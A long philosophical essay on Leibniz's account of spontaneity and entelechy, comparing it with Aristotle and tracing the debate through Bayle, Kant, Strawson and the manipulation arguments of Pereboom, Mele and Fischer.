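This reply is reasonable, but it implies that without the blow there would have been no pain, although God's plan connects the two. On the view of causes suggested earlier, that may be enough to make the blow a cause of the pain. Leibniz can still deny that the blow produces the pain directly.

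One objection was that no soul would choose to hurt itself. Leibniz replied that what a soul does voluntarily is only part of what it does spontaneously. When a dog feels pain, the pain comes from its own soul, but the dog neither wants the pain nor knows that it is coming.

He also denied that the change is as sudden as it looks. While the dog eats, the man standing behind it with the stick is already affecting its body very slightly, and its soul represents these effects in perceptions too faint to notice. As the stick comes down, these perceptions develop into pain, which the dog can't miss. Leibniz gives a similar account of a man who is stung by an insect while eating jam. Before it stings, the insect is already affecting the man's body a little, and his soul is already representing this. Roinila (2016), in *Leibniz, Bayle and the Controversy on Sudden Change*, draws attention to another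 of Leibniz's suggestions, that a pleasure may sometimes consist of small perceptions, each of which would be a pain if it were larger, so that pleasure and pain would be closer than they seem.

Unnoticed perceptions also explain how a soul can follow a series of states it doesn't know. Bayle compared the soul to an animal singing from a score, which must see the score, remember it or have muscles arranged to produce the right notes. Leibniz replied that the soul's present perceptions are its score. They contain the soul's future, but they are too many and too confused for it to read, just as we can't pick out one voice in the noise of a crowd. He thought people who enjoy musical harmony are counting the beats of the sound without knowing it.

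This is a good answer to the charge that the change is too sudden, since a dog may well hear somebody behind it without attending to the sound. But Leibniz also holds that the dog's soul has contained traces of the blow since God created it, long before there was a man or a stick, and ordinary experience of faint sounds gives very little support for that.

To explain how a soul without parts can change, Leibniz distinguished always doing the same thing from always following the same law. A body travelling along a parabola keeps changing direction, but a single formula describes its whole path. A soul can likewise follow one law through many different states. An atom could not do this, because at each moment it retains only its present direction. If nothing forced it to keep turning, it would leave the curve and continue in a straight line. A soul, Leibniz says, retains something of all its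 past states, and with them the law by which its direction changes.

The soul also has many perceptions at once, and each tends towards its own change. Leibniz thinks these perceptions do what wheels and springs do in a machine.

Bayle called Leibniz's system an important advance and wrote that it would be the real solution to the difficulties once Leibniz had fully developed it. Roinila nevertheless thinks the dispute ended unresolved, with Bayle still favoring occasionalism. Bayle died ten years before Leibniz's last reply appeared in print.

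### Why this perception and not another?

Leibniz still has to explain why the faint perception of a man with a raised stick leads to a perception of a blow rather than, say, of more bread. Rutherford finds Leibniz's real explanation in the soul's nature, which is to represent what happens in its body, rather than in the law of the series. In a passage that Roinila quotes, Leibniz adds that when one thing causes another, a soul's perception of the first causes its perception of the second. So the perception of the raised stick leads to the perception of the blow because, in the physical world, the raised stick leads to the blow.

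Rutherford points out that we can't explain why the soul's states come in this order without first describing how sticks and other bodies behave. The soul's states are still spontaneous, because the stick does not act on the soul.

This would be less of a problem if Leibniz thought that bodies existed independently of souls. But in the same exchange he says that the things we perceive are only orderly appearances, apart from force, which belongs to substances. He also held that the laws of mechanics depend on entelechies. His explanation therefore seems circular, because it uses the behaviour of bodies to explain what happens in souls, and souls to explain the behaviour of bodies. It also seems to use the wrong laws, since Leibniz insists that souls do not follow the laws of mechanics.

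Rutherford suggests that the soul's activity may aim to produce a series of perceptions of a universe that obeys mechanical laws. These laws would then be part of the activity's goal, not causes of it. Similarly, a score determines which note a pianist plays next without moving the pianist's fingers.

This removes the circularity, because a soul can represent a universe according to a plan without there being a separate universe that the plan describes. But Rutherford offers it as speculation, and the goal would be strange for a dog. Leibniz remarks in a private note on Bayle's objections that a soul sometimes meets with pain while tending towards new pleasures. The dog's desire for more bread doesn't explain why it feels a blow instead, so the explanation has to come from the plan for the whole universe that God put into its soul.

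### A hand moves a cup

Leibniz accepted the ordinary way of saying that one thing acts on another. He told Arnauld that we are right to say that the will moves the arm, as long as we understand what makes this true. In section 49 of the *Monadology*, he attributes action to a monad insofar as its perceptions are distinct, and passion (being acted on) insofar as they are confused. He adds in section 50 that one created thing acts on another when the first contains the reason for what happens in the second. According to section 51, this influence is only "ideal". It works through God, who took the first thing into account when he arranged the second.

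The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference in terms of change, with the active substance's perceptions becoming more distinct and the passive one's more confused. The dog's perceptions can become more confused even though it perceives the blow much more strongly than the faint perceptions that came before, because Leibniz did not think that a strong perception has to be distinct. A colour can be vivid, yet seeing it doesn't reveal what produces it. Similarly, the dog's pain is hard to ignore but doesn't show the dog where it came from.

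Suppose a thirsty woman pulls a cup towards her. For the purposes of physics, we can say that her hand pulls the cup. But a hand and a cup are both collections of things rather than true substances. The true substances involved are the woman's soul and the monads in the cup.

The woman's soul passes from thirst to a decision to drink, and then to perceptions of her arm moving and the cup approaching. All of these arise from the soul's own earlier states. Meanwhile, her arm moves as its muscles and nerves require. Each monad in the cup also produces new perceptions that correspond to the cup's new position, without receiving anything from the woman's soul.

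She is active because the reason the cup moves towards her at this moment is much clearer in her than in the cup. She perceives the cup, wants a drink and knows what she is doing. The monads in the cup represent all this too, since every monad represents the whole universe, but very confusedly. When God planned the world, he fitted their states to her decision.

The roles can change within the same event. If the cup is hot and she snatches her hand away, the cup's heat explains her movement, so in this respect the cup acts and she is acted on. Even while she is pulling the cup, its hardness explains why her fingertips flatten. In section 52, Leibniz accepts that action and passion among created things are always mutual. God finds reasons in each of two substances for adapting the other to it, and a substance that is active in one respect is passive in another.

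Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a real difference between agent and patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Puryear thinks ideal influence is a genuine form of causal influence, while Sleigh holds the more common view that the interaction is only apparent.

The answer seems to depend on what we want the difference between acting and being acted on to explain. If an agent is whatever produces a change, Leibniz leaves no difference, because the monads in the cup produce their new states as fully as the woman's soul produces hers. But there is a difference if an agent is whatever contains the reason for a change, because the woman's decision explains more about the cup's movement than anything in the cup does, however we describe the event.

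The difference between acting and being acted on is less secure when neither thing has a mind. When one billiard ball rolls into another, we can treat either ball as the one at rest in physics. Leibniz says we should attribute the motion to whichever ball makes the events easiest to understand. It's not clear that this choice reflects a fact about the balls rather than about what we find easy to understand.

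The dog's case raises no such doubt. The man decided to hit it, and his decision explains the pain far better than anything the dog could perceive while it was eating. So by Leibniz's standard the man acts and the dog is acted on, even though the dog's own soul produces the pain.

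## Where do the two notions of entelechy agree and differ?

Aristotle would have found Bayle's example of the dog hit with a stick much less puzzling, because on his account the stick causes the pain and only what the dog does next, such as running away, comes from the dog. Leibniz held that the pain and the wish to run both come from the same source within the dog, and he used Aristotle's term "entelechy" for that source.

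| Question | Aristotle | Leibniz |
|---|---|---|
| What is an entelechy? | The condition of being complete or actual | A simple substance, or the primitive force in it |
| Where are there entelechies? | Wherever something is actual; only in living bodies is the entelechy a soul | Everywhere, since all of reality consists of them or results from them |
| Does a self-changing thing have parts? | Yes, one that causes the motion and one that undergoes it | No |
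| Can its power lie idle? | Yes, as in sleep | No, it always acts, though obstacles limit what it achieves |
| Do other things help to cause its changes? | Yes | No, apart from God |

### What happens when the duck dies

Death shows the difference between a condition and a thing. When a duck dies, its entelechy in Aristotle's sense ends, because the body can no longer do what living bodies do. Nothing leaves the body, just as nothing leaves wax when it melts and loses its shape.

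For Leibniz, the duck's entelechy still exists. Strickland explains that Leibniz accepted an old principle that natural things perish only when their parts separate. A simple substance has no parts, so only God could destroy it. Leibniz thought this was true of animal souls too, but he denied that they were fully immortal, because they don't know themselves as human souls do.

Some of Leibniz's more careful statements come closer to Aristotle's pairing of form with matter. Zhang (2012), in *Reintroduction of the Aristotelian Entelechy in Leibniz's Theory of Substance*, quotes a 1703 letter to de Volder in which the entelechy is only the active side of a monad. A passive force, which Leibniz calls primary matter, completes the entelechy. Leibniz had already told the mathematician Johann Bernoulli that the active without the passive is incomplete. But Aristotle's matter is flesh or bronze,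 while primary matter in a monad is, as Strickland puts it, merely the extent to which the monad is limited and falls short of God.

Aristotle's forms also belong to kinds, so two ducks have the same sort of soul, whereas Leibniz gives every substance a nature of its own.

New World Encyclopedia's *Entelechy* traces both uses of the word to the idea that living bodies must contain something metaphysically distinctive, which is only partly right. Aristotle also applied the word to bricks while builders are laying them. And if entelechies are everywhere, as Leibniz thought, their presence can't distinguish a duck from a stone. The duck differs from the stone because it has a single dominant entelechy, which is its soul.

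### Changing without parts

The two positions in the third row may be compatible, although they seem to contradict each other. A monad can only change itself as a whole, and Aristotle thought that nothing could do this. But his argument showed only that a self-mover must act in one respect and undergo the action in another, which a monad may do because it has an active and a passive side.

The match is imperfect because the duck's soul moves its body, whereas the active side of a monad does not move the passive side, which is a limit on the monad's activity. Still, Leibniz could accept what is sound in Aristotle's argument without giving his monads parts.

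Aristotle and Leibniz disagree more deeply about idle powers. Leibniz kept Aristotle's expression "first entelechy" but dropped the idea that a power can rest, as a duck's does when it sleeps. In a passage of the *New Essays* that Myrdal quotes, Leibniz calls faculties without any act "mere fictions".

Zhang pairs Leibniz's primitive and derivative forces with Aristotle's first and second entelechies. The labels suggest this pairing, but the pairs work differently because Aristotle's second entelechy can bring an idle ability into use, while Leibniz's primitive force is never idle, so a derivative force can't bring it into use.

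This disagreement doesn't settle the one about outside causes. A substance's powers could always be active, as Leibniz holds, even if other things help cause its changes, as Aristotle holds.

### The six cases again

The table below lists what each philosopher would probably count as the source of the change in the six opening cases. Leibniz's answers for the stones and the clock come from his physics. Strictly speaking, he thought these bodies were collections of substances.

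| Case | Aristotle | Leibniz |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown stone | The thrower | Force in the stone, which the throw only directs |
| Falling stone | Whatever made it heavy or removed the ledge | Force in the stone, already at work on the ledge |
| Wound-up clock | The maker and the owner | Force in the spring and wheels |
| Growing oak | The oak, with help from outside | Its soul for the soul's states, its body for the growth |
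| Duck swimming upstream | The duck | Its soul for what it perceives and wants, its body for the paddling |
| Person raising an arm | The person | The soul for the decision, the body for the movement |

Aristotle sees an important difference between a falling stone and a thrown one, because only the falling stone moves according to its nature. Leibniz sees much less difference between them. He wrote in the *Essay in Dynamics* that "every passion of a body is spontaneous", which includes a stone's response to the hand that throws it.

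Aristotle and Leibniz agree that the clock is not a true source of its ticking, but for different reasons. For Aristotle, it is because the clock's form came from outside. Its metal naturally tends to fall, but not to tell the time. For Leibniz, it is because the clock is many things and not one. He can accept that the spring strives, since a drawn bow is one of his own examples of active force.

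As a result, Aristotle and Leibniz rank the clock and the falling stone differently. Aristotle ranks the stone well above the clock because the stone at least has a nature of its own. Leibniz ranks them equally, since each is a collection with force in it. Myrdal adds that Leibniz thought all bodies ultimately consist of organic ones, so that even a ball's bouncing derives from the activity of microscopic animals inside it. The clock's metal would then be full of genuine sources of change, but the clock itself would not be one of them.

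The two accounts also differ on how an oak grows. In the letter to de Volder that Zhang quotes, Leibniz includes plants among the bodies that have a dominant monad. If an oak has one, Leibniz can say, as Aristotle could not, that something in the tree owes none of its changes to sun, rain or soil. But this monad has no size and doesn't grow. The wood and leaves grow by mechanical processes, and Leibniz warns in the *New System* against using souls to explain the details of what bodies do. Aristotle's oak depends on its surroundings, but its soul helps explain why it grows as it does.

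Suppose a drought kills an oak. Aristotle can say that growth was the oak's own doing and that the drought stopped it from outside. For Leibniz, the oak's entelechy produces the states that correspond to withering just as fully as those that correspond to sprouting. Because all these states have the same origin, he can say that the weather acts on the oak only in the sense that the weather contains the reason for the withering.

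Aristotle therefore uses the idea of an inner source mainly to distinguish among a thing's changes. A duck can swim upstream, have its heart pound at the sight of a fox and drift off on a flood, but only the swimming is fully its own. Leibniz uses the idea to distinguish true substances from everything else, and all of a true substance's changes come from within. Aristotle's distinction is more useful for separating what a duck does from what merely happens to it. Leibniz's is better at exposing a prior question that is easy to miss, whether the duck is one thing at all.

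### What Leibniz thought he owed to Aristotle

Leibniz usually presented the change as a clearer statement of an old idea. He writes in the *New System* that Aristotle calls these principles first entelechies, while "I call them, perhaps more intelligibly, primitive forces". In 1697 he told the missionary Joachim Bouvet that the forms or entelechies of the ancients were nothing but forces. In November 1715, a year before he died, he was still equating Aristotle's entelechy with force or activity in a letter to his French correspondent Nicolas Rémond.

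Leibniz was more careful in the *New Essays*, a reply to the English philosopher John Locke written in 1703–4. He admits there that Aristotle used "entelechy" so broadly that it covers all action and all effort, but he thinks it more appropriate to keep the word for primitive forces and to call the derivative ones "effort". So he knew that he was narrowing the word, though he doesn't mention this in the letter to Rémond.

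The change is larger than Leibniz admits. Aristotle's use is broad because he applies the word to a way of being that a builder's work, a statue's shape and a sleeping animal's soul can all share. Leibniz describes that use as a large class of actions and efforts from which he picks the basic ones, but a statue's shape is neither an action nor an effort.

The theologian Austin Farrer suggests where the other meaning came from in his introduction to a 1951 edition of Leibniz's *Theodicy*, a book on God's justice and the origin of evil. On Farrer's account, Leibniz used the ancient word "entelechy" for the substantial form he had learned about as a student. He had not searched through Aristotle for something to fill a gap in modern philosophy. The new science had discredited both the doctrine of substantial forms and the term. "Entelechy" sounded more general and had Aristotle's authority,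 so Leibniz could use it while redefining what it stood for.

Farrer's explanation fits the evidence well. Leibniz was fairly faithful to Aristotle's view that a natural thing has an inner form that accounts for its activity. He was also right that *entelecheia* is closely connected with activity. But he changed the word's meaning by applying it to a thing that acts, whereas Aristotle had applied it to a condition. He also dropped the idea of an ability that a thing has even when it isn't using it, which was why Aristotle called the soul a first entelechy.

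Leibniz's use of Aristotle's definition of the spontaneous follows the same pattern. In the *Theodicy* (1710) he accepts that an action is spontaneous when its principle is in the agent. Aristotle had used an inner origin to exclude forced movements, and Leibniz's early examples do the same. Strickland cites a short paper on free will in which Leibniz says that someone pulled into a house by force doesn't go there freely. Leibniz also says, with less hesitation than Aristotle, that people who throw their goods overboard in a storm act freely, because nobody forces them to save themselves.

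Strickland points out that the distinction is hard to maintain if substances never act on one another. If an act is free whenever its reason lies inside the agent, then everything a substance does would seem to be free, including what it doesn't will. Leibniz accepts in section 65 of the *Theodicy* that, strictly speaking, a soul has in itself the principle of everything it does and undergoes, as does every other simple substance. But he holds that only intelligent substances are free. He adds that we may still say the senses affect the soul, much as followers of Copernicus still talk about the sunrise.

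This answers Strickland's objection, but it removes a distinction that Aristotle's definition made. His definition separated some of a person's movements from others. Leibniz repeats it, but for him everything a substance undergoes must meet it. Myrdal therefore distinguishes two senses of spontaneity. In the traditional sense, a spontaneous thing is an originator of change. In Leibniz's special sense, it is the only created source of all its own states.

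### How a description of Leibniz became a description of Aristotle

The two notions are easy to conflate, as Strickland's introduction to his 2006 collection shows. He writes that Leibniz's substances "bring about their own changes from one state to another". He adds that Leibniz sometimes called them entelechies for this reason, "entelechy" being Aristotle's word for a source or principle of action.

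Eight years later, the computer scientist De Florio applied the phrase to Aristotle. In *Behavior, Organization, Substance* (2014), which compares several ways of classifying systems, he writes that Aristotle distinguished passive substances from active ones and called the active ones entelechies, which "bring about their own changes from one state to another". He quotes these words without giving a source. He cites Strickland's book for the next quotation in the passage, which also consists of Strickland's words about Leibniz.

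The phrase is a good summary of Leibniz, provided we remember God's part in the changes. It is wrong about Aristotle in three ways:

- Aristotle's word doesn't name a class of substances. The building of a house is an entelechy, but it isn't a substance that brings about its own changes.
- The soul is the most favourable case, since it is an entelechy and also a source of motion. But the changes that a duck's soul brings about are in the duck's body, not in the soul.
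- The whole duck does move itself, but for Aristotle the duck *has* an entelechy and isn't one.

Strickland's gloss probably encouraged the mistake. The soul is a principle of action, and scholastic philosophers thought of substantial forms in the same way, but that isn't what "entelechy" meant.

De Florio also matches Aristotle's supposed distinction with one that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues drew in the 1940s. They called an object's behaviour active if the object supplied the energy for it. By that test, a wound-up clock is active, while an oak is hardly active because it grows on sunlight. Aristotle would rank the oak above the clock. De Florio's comparison of monads with programs that run separately, each with its own internal model of the rest, is much better because it captures how monads can correspond without exchanging anything.

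A year later, De Florio returned to the word for a different purpose. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (2015) starts from Sachs's translation, "being-at-work-staying-itself", and calls a system an entelechy if it keeps its identity by adjusting to disturbances. A merely elastic system has a fixed breaking point, like a house that can withstand wind only up to a certain strength.

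His example is a program that sends messages over an unreliable channel. It sends spare copies in case some get lost. An elastic program always sends the same number, which is wasteful on good days and too few on very bad ones. An entelechy keeps estimating how unreliable the channel is about to become. Let Π be its forecast for some later moment, Y the unreliability it prepares to withstand, and ε a small safety margin. It then chooses Y so that

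0 < Y − Π < ε

Such a system prepares for slightly more disturbance than it predicts. De Florio distinguishes these systems from "antifragile" ones, which improve by learning from disturbances but may stop being the same system as a result.

In this use, an entelechy is a thing that we can count, as in Leibniz. But unlike a monad, it has to sense and respond to its surroundings, and the idea that it works to stay the same comes from Sachs's reading of Aristotle. A rock-like fish on the seabed would qualify. The program differs from the fish in one respect that mattered to Aristotle. The fish works to go on being a fish, but the program works to preserve a standard that its designers wrote, because De Florio defines a computer system's identity as compliance with its specification.

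## Is a thing still the source of its acts if its nature was given to it?

Leibniz thought that a soul produces all its own states but not itself. In a passage of the *New Essays* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls a soul's nature an "inner source" and says that the soul must have received it from a universal cause, namely God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his substances as "programmed at creation". Immanuel Kant thought that human beings, on Leibniz's account, were no freer than a clock, which also runs by itself after someone else has made and wound it.

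### What Kant grants and what he denies

In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz calls the human soul a kind of spiritual automaton. Kant replied in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if our freedom were no more than this, it would be no better than that of a turnspit, a kitchen machine that turns meat over a fire by itself once someone has wound it up.

Kant grants Leibniz a good deal. He accepts that we call a motion free when its cause lies inside the moving thing, as with a clock or a projectile in flight. He also accepts that people act on ideas and desires that their own faculties produce, and he is willing to call this psychological freedom. But he denies that it is enough for moral responsibility, for the following reason:

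1. Everything that happens in time follows necessarily from what came before it.
2. The past is no longer in my power.
3. So whatever determines my action is not in my power when I act.

Kant says it makes no difference whether the determining causes are inside or outside the person, or whether they are instincts or reasons. A thief who stole because of his own thoughts still stole because of an earlier state of himself, which followed from an even earlier one.

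Kant adds that even a being that owed its existence to nothing else would be no freer, because it would still only be continuing a series of events that it never began. So this argument applies equally to a turnspit that someone wound and to one that had been turning forever.

A few pages later, Kant also argues that if God created us, and our actions in time belong to us as we really are, then each of us is like a machine by Vaucanson, the French inventor of a mechanical duck that appeared to eat and digest. Many of the causes of the machine's movements are inside it, but the last and highest is "in a foreign hand". If the machine were conscious, it would be a thinking automaton, but it would be wrong to take its spontaneity for freedom.

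Kant's own solution is that the chain of causes in time governs only how we appear. As we are in ourselves, outside time, we each create our own character, so the thief could have left the money alone. Kant admits that we cannot understand how this works, but thinks we can be sure of it through the moral law. Without that assurance, it is hard to say what a choice outside time would be.

### Leibniz's three conditions of freedom

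In section 288 of the *Theodicy*, Leibniz says that freedom requires intelligence and contingency as well as spontaneity. Every simple substance has spontaneity, but animals lack intelligence, which he calls the soul of freedom and defines as a clear knowledge of what one is deliberating about. In a substance that also has intelligence, he says, spontaneity becomes a mastery over its actions.

An action is contingent if its opposite involves no contradiction. A thief's taking some money is contingent because there is no contradiction in his walking past it, as there would be in a triangle with four sides. Leibniz nevertheless thought it certain in advance that the thief would take the money, because the will always follows its strongest inclination. He described this by saying that reasons incline the will without necessitating it.

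Leibniz rejects the idea that freedom requires an even balance between options. In a traditional example, an ass stands between two equally attractive meadows. Leibniz concedes that it would starve if the attractions were exactly equal, but he argues that they never could be, because no plane through the middle of the ass would divide the universe, or even the animal's insides, into two matching halves.

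Scholars disagree about the role of contingency. Mormino (2024), in *Free Will in Leibniz's Thought*, argues that freedom is a perfection and has nothing to do with the possibility of being otherwise in another possible world. In his view, that possibility only explains how our actions can be wrong. Garcia (2019), in *Leibniz on Agential Contingency and Explanation of Rational Action*, defends a larger role for contingency, arguing that Leibniz can consistently say both that the future can be read in the present and that an agent's actions are contingent.

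Whatever Leibniz intended, contingency does not answer Kant's objection. Kant objects that the causes of the theft lay in a past that the thief could no longer affect. That would still be true if the theft were contingent in Leibniz's sense, meaning that the thief could have not stolen without contradiction.

Intelligence is a better answer, at least to the comparison with a turnspit. The machine keeps turning when the meat is burning, whereas a cook who notices the smoke has a reason to stop and can act on it. Kant knew this but thought it irrelevant to responsibility, because noticing the smoke and caring about the meat also have causes in the past.

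Pierre Bayle had already used a similar comparison against followers of Descartes, who argued that we must be free because we feel free. He imagined a weathervane that was always given a wish to turn in the direction the wind pushed it. Unaware of the wind, it would believe that it moved itself. Leibniz quoted the passage in the *Theodicy*. He agreed that our feeling of independence proves nothing, but he thought that pre-established harmony showed our spontaneity to be real, since no other created thing acts on the soul. Yet a weathervane turned by an internal spring instead of the wind would still be very close to Kant's turnspit.

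### Grades of spontaneity

Leibniz sometimes treats free actions as more spontaneous than other actions, which seems odd if every state of every substance is spontaneous. Julia Jorati explains this by distinguishing three kinds of spontaneity. In a review of her 2017 book, *Leibniz on Causation and Agency*, Bobro describes each kind as more demanding than the last. The definitions in the table follow McDonough's *Comments on Julia Jorati's “How to be More Spontaneous”* (2016), a reply to a conference paper of hers.

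| Kind | What it excludes | A change that has it | A change that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | Real influence from other created things | A dog's pain when a stick hits it | None, miracles aside |
| Agent | "Ideal" influence, where the reason for the change lies in something else | The dog's running towards bread | The dog's pain |
| Rational | Determination by inclinations and perceptions other than reason | Keeping a promise because one judges it right | Breaking it in a fit of temper |

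A bare monad, such as one in a block of marble, has the first kind as fully as any soul does. An animal that pursues what it wants also has the second. Only a being with reason can have the third, which Jorati identifies with Leibnizian freedom. The second kind restores much of the purpose of Aristotle's notion of an inner origin, because it distinguishes what the dog does from what happens to it.

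Jorati thinks that all three kinds of spontaneity consist in being free of something external, and that what counts as external differs for each. In the third, even a person's own temper counts as external, because Jorati takes reason to be the part of the mind we should identify with most strongly. McDonough doubts this. On his reading, Leibniz's wise person tames and uses the passions rather than driving them out as something external. He also finds the second kind unclear. He asks whether his spontaneity falls when a doctor sets his broken leg, because someone else is acting on him, or rises, because he is better off.

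McDonough's objections concern what unites the three kinds, and distinguishing them is useful even if he is right. The distinctions don't explain, as Kant demanded, how an action could be up to me if the past has already determined it, since an action with rational spontaneity also follows from the soul's earlier states. Leibniz is answering a different question, about which of the many things that come from within me are most fully my doing. Kant had no good reason to dismiss that question as a "wretched subterfuge", because any account of responsibility has to distinguish a considered choice from a fit of temper, even if it also needs more.

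### Choosing one's own nature

The British philosopher Galen Strawson has turned the demand for something more into an argument that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls it the Basic Argument. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, on your values and preferences for example.
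2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in some respects.
3. To be responsible for that, you must have chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. But you can choose only in the light of some principles that you already have. Call them P1.
5. To be responsible for your choice, you must be responsible for P1, so you must have chosen P1 in the light of earlier principles, P2.
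6. The same applies to P2, and so on without end.

Strawson argues that nobody is truly responsible, because nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. His argument doesn't depend on determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If part of your character came about by chance, you didn't choose that part either.

He also gives a less abstract version. We start with a character that heredity and early experience gave us. We can change ourselves later, but how we try to do so, and how far we succeed, depends on the character we started with.

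Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain "true" responsibility, the kind that would make it at least intelligible that some people justly suffer eternal torment and others justly enjoy eternal bliss. He thinks ordinary life makes us believe in it. If you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake and someone on the steps of the shop is collecting for famine relief, it will seem entirely up to you what you do next. Strawson thinks it will still seem that way even if you accept his argument.

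Leibniz describes a similar regress in section 51 of the *Theodicy*. He says that we will to act but do not, strictly speaking, will to will, since otherwise we could also will to have the will to will, and so on to infinity. He concludes that freedom cannot require this. Strawson argues from his own regress that responsibility does require something of the kind and is therefore impossible.

So the dispute is mainly about step 2. Strawson cites Kant as accepting this requirement and thinking that we meet it, because Kant held that people create their own characters. A choice made outside time would avoid an infinite series of earlier choices. But we could still ask what principles guided the timeless self when it chose its character. If it had none, the choice looks arbitrary, and if it had some, we can ask where they came from.

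### The professor and the zygote

Two other arguments rely less on a principle like step 2 and more on our reactions to particular cases. Both target compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true.

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons:

- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum considers what to do. This makes him reason very selfishly, and he decides to kill her.
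- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and he makes the same decision years later.
- His family and community trained him as a child to reason in this way.
- He is an ordinary man in a deterministic world who came to reason selfishly through ordinary causes.

In all four cases, the process behind Plum's decision meets the conditions set by leading compatibilists, according to a summary from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology. Pereboom expects us to agree that the first Plum is not responsible. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he concludes that we lack the free will at issue, though he thinks morality and a meaningful life could survive without it.

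Alfred Mele's case has a single intervention, at the beginning. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote (a fertilised egg) will lead to that event. She places that zygote in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, a healthy and self-controlled man who deliberates well. Thirty years later, he judges that a certain action would be best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

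Mele's argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not free or responsible, because of how Diana made his zygote. The second is that in a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how anyone else's does. If both are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible. Mele is undecided about the first premise.

### Diana and Leibniz's God

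At the end of the *Theodicy*, Leibniz also retells and continues a story about a man whose maker knew what he would do. The story comes from a dialogue by Lorenzo Valla, a fifteenth-century Italian scholar. In Valla's part, Apollo tells the young Roman Sextus Tarquinius that he will commit terrible crimes because Jupiter gave him a wicked soul. One of Valla's speakers objects that Jupiter would then be punishing Sextus for what Jupiter had done. The other admits that he can't answer.

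In Leibniz's continuation, Jupiter tells Sextus that he can be wise and happy if he gives up Rome, and Sextus refuses. A priest named Theodorus then dreams of a palace in which every hall is a possible world. In one, Sextus buys a garden, finds treasure and dies old and loved. In another, he becomes a king in Thrace. The highest hall holds the actual world, with the wicked Sextus in it. The goddess Pallas explains that her father, Jupiter, did not make Sextus wicked. She says that Sextus had always been wicked as a possibility, and that Jupiter only gave existence to the best world, which included him.

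Like Diana, Leibniz's God brings someone into existence knowing everything that person will do. But Diana wants Ernie's action and designs him to perform it, whereas God wants the best world and permits the crimes it contains. God also finds Sextus already complete among the possibilities, rather than designing him. And Diana relies on thirty years of outside causes acting on Ernie, while everything in Sextus's soul comes from Sextus.

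The claim that God only selects does not help much. Diana could say that a man with exactly Ernie's zygote and history was always possible, and that she merely made him actual. Sextus had no more say in which possibility he was than Ernie had in the arrangement of his atoms. Pallas tells Theodorus that the happy Sextuses are not strictly the same man as Sextus, so he could not have led their good lives.

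Leibniz also defends God by comparing him to a river current that carries boats downstream. The current causes the boats' speed, but the heavily laden ones go more slowly because of their load. In the same way, Leibniz argues, God gives creatures whatever is positive in them, and their faults come from their natural limits. If this works, it clears God of making Sextus wicked, but it doesn't resolve the problem for Sextus, who did not choose his limits.

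The complaint in Valla's dialogue concerns both whether Sextus is responsible and whether Jupiter is entitled to punish him. We could think that Ernie is fully responsible for what he does and still think that Diana should not be the one to blame him for it.

### Does it matter where the agent came from?

One reply to all these cases is that responsibility depends on how agents are now, not on how they came to be that way. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, argued in the 1970s that people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. Someone who writes a letter because they wholeheartedly want to is free in this sense, unlike a drug addict moved by a craving they hate. Frankfurt thought it was irrelevant where the desires came from. Bobro notes that Leibniz, as Jorati reads him, is close to modern theories of this type, on which people's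 own impulses can undermine their autonomy.

Michael McKenna defends a view of this kind against Pereboom by taking the four cases in the opposite order. If we start with the ordinary Plum and find him responsible, and no difference between neighbouring cases matters, then the manipulated Plum is responsible too. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, treats Ernie in the same way. Suppose that John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident, although they used contraception. It would be strange if this affected whether he is responsible for something he does thirty years later. Nor would it matter if they had wanted a child, or even if they had hoped and believed that conceiving at that exact moment would lead him to perform this action. Fischer can't see why it should matter more if a goddess has the plan.

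His clearest example is a fertility clinic where a random-number generator determines whether a robot will place a certain zygote in Mary while she sleeps. The robot has no plans for anyone. If Diana slips into the clinic and places the same zygote, and everything else stays the same, Ernie lives the same life. It's hard to believe that he is responsible in one case but not the other.

Fischer calls the result a stalemate rather than a proof of compatibilism, because someone who starts from Diana can extend their doubts to the robot and to ordinary parents. That seems right. The cases show that a designer's intentions make little difference to Ernie, which also resolves Kant's second difficulty, about the foreign hand, but not his first, about the past.

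Other philosophers think history does matter. Fischer's own theory requires people to act from a process that responds to reasons and is their own, and whether it is their own depends partly on how they acquired it. This explains why the button in Pereboom's first case is so disturbing, since the neuroscientists interfere with Plum, who already has his own way of thinking. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that the neuroscientists' activity becomes part of the process that leads to the decision, so that this process is no longer an exercise of Plum's agency at all.

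Neither point applies easily to Ernie. Diana overrode nothing, because there was no earlier Ernie with values of his own, and she took no further part after placing the zygote. By Buckareff's standard, Leibniz's God may be more of a threat than Diana, because he helps to produce every state of every substance for as long as it exists.

Mickelson suggests instead that Ernie may seem unfree because he did not create himself, which has nothing to do with deterministic laws. If so, Mele's story shows that nobody could have had freedom in the first place, as Strawson concludes, rather than that determinism takes it away. Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, replies that lacking control over how one's zygote came about undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions. On his view, Ernie's lack of control over his own beginning is not enough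 to excuse him, since we all lack it.

### Partly causes of our own characters

Aristotle held only that people are *partly* causes of their characters, though Strawson thinks it natural to suppose that he also believed in true responsibility. In *Nicomachean Ethics* III.5, Aristotle adds that we control our actions from start to finish if we know the circumstances, but control only the beginning of our characters, because they grow a little at a time without our noticing, as an illness does. Aristotle approves of laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have avoided getting drunk.

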